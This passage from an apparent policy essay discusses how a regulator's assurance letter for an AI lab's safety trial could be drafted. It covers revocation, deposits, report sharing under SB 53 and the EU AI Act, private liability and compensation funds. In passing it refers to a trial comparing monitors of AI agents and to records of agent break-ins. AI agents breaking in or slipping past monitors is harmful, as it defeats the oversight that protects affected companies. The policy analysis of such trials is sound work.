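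The regulator needs to be able to withdraw the assurance quickly if the trial becomes dangerous, while the lab needs to know that its own test results will not be used against it after a change of leadership. These needs are largely compatible, because stopping a trial does not require penalising past conduct. A letter that the regulator could revoke "at any time and for any reason", with no protection for earlier conduct, would leave the lab open to penalties over all 90 problems the day after revocation.

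The regulator may also want a milder sanction than withdrawal. IAPS describes a bond-like arrangement for voluntary reporting, in which developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages as they take part in good faith. A lab that sent its monthly figures late could lose part of its deposit but keep its protection.

### Other authorities and private claims

> This assurance binds only the authorities that sign it. They will share the lab's trial reports with another authority only if that authority accepts the same limits on penalties, the law requires them to share the reports, or they need to share them to prevent serious harm. This assurance does not affect anyone's right to compensation.

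Without the limit on sharing, a lab could make a candid incident report to an authority that had promised leniency, then face an inquiry from another that had not. SB 53 lets the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act allows European regulators to share information with their American counterparts (LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*).

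The draft limits sharing but makes an exception for serious harm, because another authority might need the information to protect people. Joint signature would be better for the lab, but each extra signatory would slow the negotiation. SB 53 may offer a shortcut. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the Office of Emergency Services may designate federal laws, regulations or guidance as a safe harbour if they are at least substantially similar to the state's standards. A federal programme for safety trials might one day qualify, though that would not protect a lab from claims under other state laws. Under any of these arrangements, a letter promising that "no government body will take action" would mislead the lab.

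For private claims, however, the draft leaves ordinary liability in place. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares three ways of dealing with harm by AI agents: ordinary liability, immunity in exchange for measures such as audits and disclosure, and compensation schemes that pay victims without proof of fault. Immunity would encourage more trials, but the three companies in the example would lose their claims because of a test they never agreed to.

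A legislature could still reduce the lab's fear of private suits without taking away those claims. It could bar claimants from using the comparison between the monitors as proof of negligence, while letting them use the records of the break-ins. US federal courts already exclude evidence of later repairs when a claimant offers it to prove earlier negligence. That rule might cover the lab's decision to adopt the new monitor, but courts often do not apply it to internal investigations, so the trial report could still be admitted.

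A compensation fund would go further, because the three companies could recover their losses without having to prove that the old monitor was inadequate. But somebody would have to finance the fund, and it might run out of money in a catastrophe. If an outside auditor runs the trial, the letter should also state that the lab remains responsible for its agents. Brundage and colleagues warn that a carelessly drafted safe harbour could leave neither the developer nor the auditor liable.
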